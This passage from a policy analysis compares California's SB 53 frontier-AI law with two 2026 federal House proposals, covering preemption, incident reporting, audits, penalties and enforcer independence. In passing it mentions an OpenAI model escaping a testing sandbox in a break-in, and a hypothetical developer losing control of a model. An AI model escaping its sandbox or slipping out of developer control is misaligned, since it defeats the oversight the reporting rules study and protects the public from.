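| March 1, 2027 | California can no longer enforce the preempted duties |
| August 28, 2027 | Last day for Commerce to open its incident reporting system |
| March 1, 2028 | Last day for existing large developers to publish a federal safety framework |

For almost six months, a company might have nowhere to send an ordinary incident report that the law required. The federal duty to tell law enforcement about imminent danger within 24 hours would apply immediately, but most incidents would not involve such danger. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal system opened.

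Section 9 also has no exception for earlier violations. If the Attorney General were suing over an incident that a company hid in 2026, the company could argue that continuing the case would "enforce" a preempted law.

Some companies might face neither state nor federal duties. The preemption clause protects developers of any AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of frontier models. California could not begin requiring incident reports for less powerful models, even though the federal bill would not require them. That could matter for incidents like Anthropic's, which involved a less powerful model.

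### What each office would keep

The three possibilities would affect SB 53 in considerably different ways. The last column applies if a court reads the FRONTIER Act as overriding existing state laws.

| Part of SB 53 | OES designates a federal rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' incident reports | Replaced for companies that opt in | End for models in testing; disputed for released models | End |
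| Internal-use summaries | Stay | Probably end | End |
| Frameworks and model reports | Stay | Probably end | Publication duties end; duty to follow a framework disputed |
| Ban on false statements | Stays | Disputed | Probably ends |
| Whistleblower protections | Stay | Probably stay | Probably stay |

OES would lose the most under the FRONTIER Act. Companies could still volunteer information, and OES could still accept reports from the public, because a public reporting channel imposes no obligation on developers. Its cybersecurity center would keep its general duties. But OES would have no right to the federal reports, and its annual report might cover only incidents that the public or companies chose to report.

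The Attorney General could no longer seek SB 53 penalties for breaches of the preempted duties. But under either federal proposal, the Attorney General could opt in to receive developers' incident reports. That would partly reverse California's 2025 decision to send those reports to OES instead. The FRONTIER Act would also let an Attorney General who had opted in sue for federal penalties.

Whistleblowers' disclosures would probably still reach the Attorney General. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers disclosures by a developer, not those by its employees, and SB 53's protections for employees are mainly employment law. Those protections could become more important if the federal bill passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Whistleblowers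 could use the bill's public reporting channel, but the bill would not protect their jobs. SB 53 would partly fill that gap, because it protects covered employees who report dangers to "a federal authority".

The June draft protects whistleblowers, but Bullock notes that it covers only those who report violations of federal law. An employee who reported a dangerous but legal project would still need California's protection.

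Both proposals preserve general state laws, so the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which targets AI developers. But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers orders as well as laws, so OpenAI might argue that a judge could not make it hire an outside auditor or send incident reports to the state. An order to isolate OpenAI's testing systems from the internet would be less open to that argument, because it would not concern disclosure, auditing or reporting.

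The FRONTIER Act would also expressly preserve California's power to regulate how businesses use AI, protect children from AI products, and set rules for the state's own purchases. But the state could not use its rules for businesses that deploy AI to impose duties on developers in how they train, evaluate or release models.

### Trahan's November revision

Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may treat the states differently, but the effect will depend on the exact wording of its preemption clause.

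A clause that let states keep stronger rules would not necessarily save all of SB 53. California has a longer reporting deadline and a narrower definition of a critical safety incident than the July bill, so OES's reporting rules would not clearly count as stronger. The whistleblower protections and the broad ban on false statements would have a better chance of surviving. The clause would also need to explain how to compare the laws. If courts compared them duty by duty, California might keep some parts of SB 53 and lose others, but if courts compared them as a whole, California might keep all of SB 53 or none of it.

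### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump's December 2025 order tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. To overturn SB 53, the order's litigation task force would have to persuade a judge that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, perhaps by arguing that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily.

The order does not appear to have stopped California from applying SB 53. OES was still interpreting the law for legislators in August 2026, and the Governor proposed strengthening it in November. If the task force won a case, the effect on each office would depend on which provisions the court struck down.

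The administration has had more success against a bill that had not yet passed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter about it. Similar pressure could discourage California's legislators from expanding SB 53, but it would not relieve OES or the Attorney General of their existing duties.

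## Would one federal administrator do better than two state offices?

A federal administrator would probably check developers' reports better than California's two offices can, because both 2026 House texts give it rules and auditors that SB 53 lacks. It would also depend much more on the priorities of one President. Neither text would put reports and penalties in the same federal office, though.

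| Function | California | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | OES | CAISI | Under Secretary |
| Asking follow-up questions | OES can ask but not insist; the Attorney General can subpoena | CAISI can order an audit after an incident | Under Secretary can require fuller reports by regulation and order an assessment |
| Making rules | OES can only accept federal reporting standards | Commerce and CAISI | Under Secretary |
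| Auditing | None | Licensed auditors | Independent auditors, plus licensed ones for the largest developers |
| Penalizing | California Attorney General | US Attorney General and state ones who opt in | The same |
| Informing the public | Both offices post anonymized annual figures | Annual incident figures for Congress and the President; published summaries of audit findings | Annual incident figures for Congress and the President; developers publish redacted audit reports |

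California falls furthest behind the federal texts on rules, audits and follow-up questions. It does better on incident figures, since its offices must post them online and the federal texts do not expressly require that. But customers would learn more from a redacted audit report that names the company than from an incident total that names no one.

### Does it help to separate reports from penalties?

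The best-known argument for separating incident reporting from enforcement comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but only United's pilots had received a warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

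Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who makes a mistake can send NASA a confidential account. NASA's analysts may call the pilot with questions before they remove the identifying details. The FAA does not use the report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it generally waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot has had a clean record for the past five years.

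*California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a note by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), compares a possible public registry of AI incidents to the systems used in aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53 uses separate offices but provides few of the protections.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mostly individuals, such as pilots | Frontier developers |
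| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| Does the collector remove the reporter's name? | Yes, before sharing the report | Only in its annual figures |
| Can the enforcer see the report? | Only if it concerns an accident or a crime | Yes, if OES passes it on |
| Does reporting protect against a penalty? | Often | No |

Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, "the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may transmit" incident reports to other authorities. This wording suggests that legislators expected the Attorney General to hold some of the reports. A careful company lawyer will therefore write every report to OES as if the Attorney General might read it, which removes much of the benefit of having two offices.

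Developers have less to fear from reporting than pilots do, because a pilot's report often describes a broken rule, while an AI incident is not in itself a violation of SB 53. But a report could show that a company ignored its own safety framework, or help the state sue under an older law.

Aviation also has compulsory reports, which are more like those SB 53 requires. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board cannot fine anyone, but it can subpoena records, examine wreckage and question the crew, so it can find out what happened without help from the FAA's enforcement staff. SB 53 gives OES no comparable powers, so separating reporting from enforcement is a bigger drawback in California than in aviation.

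The case for combining the functions is that the office that reads the reports knows what to ask. After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, when OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether any harm was continuing. An office with both the report and subpoena power could have asked OpenAI those questions immediately. It could also notice which developers had not reported. If two developers described the same failure in their monitoring software, an enforcer who read both reports could ask a third developer that used the software whether it had checked for the failure.

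Such an office might treat every report as the start of a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. They suggest laws could let companies anonymize and combine reports, so nobody suffers for finding a problem. That would work fairly well for near misses, but it would make follow-up questions almost impossible after a serious incident.

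The federal texts would do less than SB 53 to reassure a nervous company. Any state attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue over their contents. The U.S. House discussion draft does contain one rule that resembles the aviation system's. If a company gave CAISI information under the section on the center's general duties, no government could use that information to regulate the activity it described. Incident reports come under a different section, so the rule probably does not protect them. It might cover audit findings, because the general duties include reviewing audits. But CAISI is also supposed to refer problems in those audits for enforcement, so Congress would need to decide whether to protect the findings or allow enforcement based on them.

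A system with two channels would make more sense than complete separation or a complete merger. Developers would have to report serious incidents to an office that could investigate them, and the enforcer could see those reports. Developers could report near misses to a separate collector, which would remove their names and keep the reports out of penalty cases.

### What would a late report cost?

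Suppose a large developer discovers on June 1 that it has lost control of a model and that somebody has been hurt, though nobody is still in danger. It reports the incident on July 16. The report is 30 days late under SB 53 and the June draft, which both allow 15 days, and would be 42 days late under the FRONTIER Act, which allows 72 hours.

| Law and method of counting | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
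|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one late report as one violation | June 16 | $1 million |
| SB 53, each day as a violation | June 16 | $30 million |
| June draft | June 16 | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act | June 4 | $42 million |

The federal texts expressly count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation. SB 53 does not, and the most natural reading is that one late report is one violation. Legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million in September 2025, according to the California State Assembly.

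Commentators disagree about whether the June draft is stricter than the state laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, writes that the draft would vastly expand liability, because the state laws cap total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may be less stringent, because the state laws do not clearly limit penalties for a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

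Zweifel-Keegan and the Future of Privacy Forum make different assumptions about how courts would count penalties. Zweifel-Keegan treats the state figure as a limit on everything a company could owe for an incident, but SB 53 limits only the penalty for each violation. A company that reported late and then lied about it could owe two penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the federal daily rule as a limit, but the draft does not state a $1 million cap on what a company can owe for one day. Two unrelated violations on the same day could cost $2 million.

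The Future of Privacy Forum may still be right about some cases. The draft counts a continuing violation by the day, while SB 53 does not specify a unit. California could argue for a smaller one, such as each customer who received a false statement about safety. A late report is hard to divide that way, so Zweifel-Keegan's conclusion is more convincing for this example. The federal ceiling is at least as high as California's and probably 30 times higher.

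Counting violations by the day gives a company a good reason to file before the deadline but a weaker reason to file long afterward. Under the June draft, a company that files a report 90 days late faces a maximum penalty of $90 million. If it stays silent for another year, the maximum rises to $455 million, but only if somebody finds out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected maximum from silence is $45.5 million, about half the cost of filing. Silence is also cheaper under SB 53 if a late report is one violation, but the amounts are much smaller, at $100,000 for silence and $1 million for filing.

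Courts would rarely impose the maximum penalty, and a judge would probably be more lenient with a company that confessed. But neither federal text guarantees that leniency. Congress could borrow from aviation by sharply reducing the penalty when a company files a late report before any official asks.

### Does the federal government have more capacity?

Bullock argues that Congress should start building federal capacity now. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the government may need to regulate it heavily, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional authority to do that. An agency cannot develop the expertise it needs in a few months, so even a modest system of reports and audits would be useful preparation.

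Bullock cites xAI as an example of a company that complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California cannot realistically make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do. Under the June draft, Commerce could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

Illinois has a similar problem with audits. Its law tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but it gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed ones. Developers choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible, unless a regulator sets independence requirements and can revoke auditors' licenses.

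The argument is persuasive about the federal government in general, but less so about the offices that would do this work. Commerce has administered complicated rules for decades, including controls on technology exports, but CAISI has not. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, and the June draft would have to turn CAISI into one. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to an official whose position does not yet exist and authorize no general budget. Like OES, whoever got the work would start with a lack of staff who have done it before.

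Commerce's most direct intervention in frontier AI also offers little reassurance about its rulemaking. On June 12, it used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock takes no firm position on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government seemed surprised by the problem and improvised with powers designed for other purposes. The company received no due process. The episode shows that Commerce can act quickly against a developer, but reveals little about whether it could write good reporting rules or supervise auditors.

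Priorities matter as much as expertise. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety and might not treat the work as important. Zweifel-Keegan notes that less than three months before the June draft, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The administration has since become more concerned about security, but it could still appoint the necessary officials and then neglect the rules.

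Bullock answers that the legal structure would be worth having even if its first administrators neglected it, because a later crisis might create the will to use it. That is a reasonable argument for the FRONTIER Act, which has no expiry date, but a poor one for the June draft. Under the draft, CAISI's new statutory basis, the reporting and auditing duties, and the power to make rules would all end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Companies would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so the full system might operate for only two years. That leaves little time to build lasting expertise, and a neglectful administration could wait for the law to expire.

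Bullock also underrates what states can do. The California Air Resources Board has written technical standards for car emissions for decades. The state's privacy regulations already cover automated decision-making, and Bullock lists them among the laws that the June draft would preempt. If the Legislature let OES write rules for AI developers, the office would need many more specialists to write good ones, but California has built expert regulators before.

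National security is a better reason to involve the federal government. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon may require classified information, which a state emergency office usually cannot get. Under the June draft, CAISI would consult the intelligence agencies when designing its evaluations. Arnold and Llerena think that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security questions, and that reports are largely wasted if they stay in an agency with little authority.

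Congress could create a federal administrator without abolishing California's system. OES can already send incident reports to the federal government, and a short amendment could explicitly allow it to send internal-use summaries too. *Trust but Verify*, by a group led by Scott Singer, also says that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy, which would be a reason to keep the state system running at least until a federal one works.

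### Who would be more independent?

California's voters elect the Attorney General separately from the Governor, and the Governor cannot dismiss the Attorney General for suing a favored company. OES has no such protection, because it is part of the Governor's administration. A Governor who wanted to avoid a fight with the AI industry could discourage OES from asking awkward questions or referring late reports to the Attorney General.

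Governors can also change their minds. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53, a lighter law which ARI quotes him as saying "does a little, not enough". He now wants the state to be able to shut models down, and his successor might want something different.

An elected Attorney General can still be biased. AI companies employ many Californians and pay a lot of tax in the state, so suing them may be unpopular. An Attorney General thinking about the next election might also prefer a case against a famous company to one about missing paperwork. But the Governor faces different pressures, so each office has some chance of correcting the other.

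After the July intrusion, for example, OES told legislators that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Attorney General still investigated OpenAI and later sued under older laws. If one office had handled everything, its first conclusion might have ended the matter.

The federal officials would all answer to the President, who can remove the Commerce Secretary, the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General. One White House decision could therefore weaken the rules, the review of reports and the lawsuits together. Trahan's November revision would require Senate confirmation for the head of the new office, but confirmation does not protect that person from dismissal.

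The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would put some limits on the executive branch. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. The Secretary would have to send each emergency order to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

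These limits would make an improvised shutdown harder, but they apply only if the government acts because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could say that an order like the one in June concerned foreign access to American technology and therefore needed no emergency finding. The limits also would not stop an administration from being too lenient.

On paper, having more enforcers would clearly reduce the risk of lenient enforcement. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so if the Attorney General declines to act, nobody else can. Under either federal text, the US Attorney General and every state attorney general who opted in could sue over the same duties.

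The federal government could stop a state's case by filing its own. If California sued a developer in February for hiding an incident, and the US Attorney General sued over the same violation in March, California would have to stop its case. If the federal case then ended in May with a court-approved settlement of $200,000, California could probably never resume, because the bills restart a state's case only when the federal one ends without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration friendly to a company could therefore protect it by suing it and then settling for a small sum. A judge might reject a plainly inadequate settlement, but courts usually give the government considerable discretion to settle.

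There are good reasons for some rule of this kind. Without one, a company might face a dozen lawsuits over one late report and get conflicting orders from different judges. Sharing confidential reports with many state offices would also increase the risk of a leak. But Congress could limit duplication without giving the US Attorney General so much control. It could, for example, let a state resume its case if the federal one stalled for a year, or let the state object before a judge approved a settlement.
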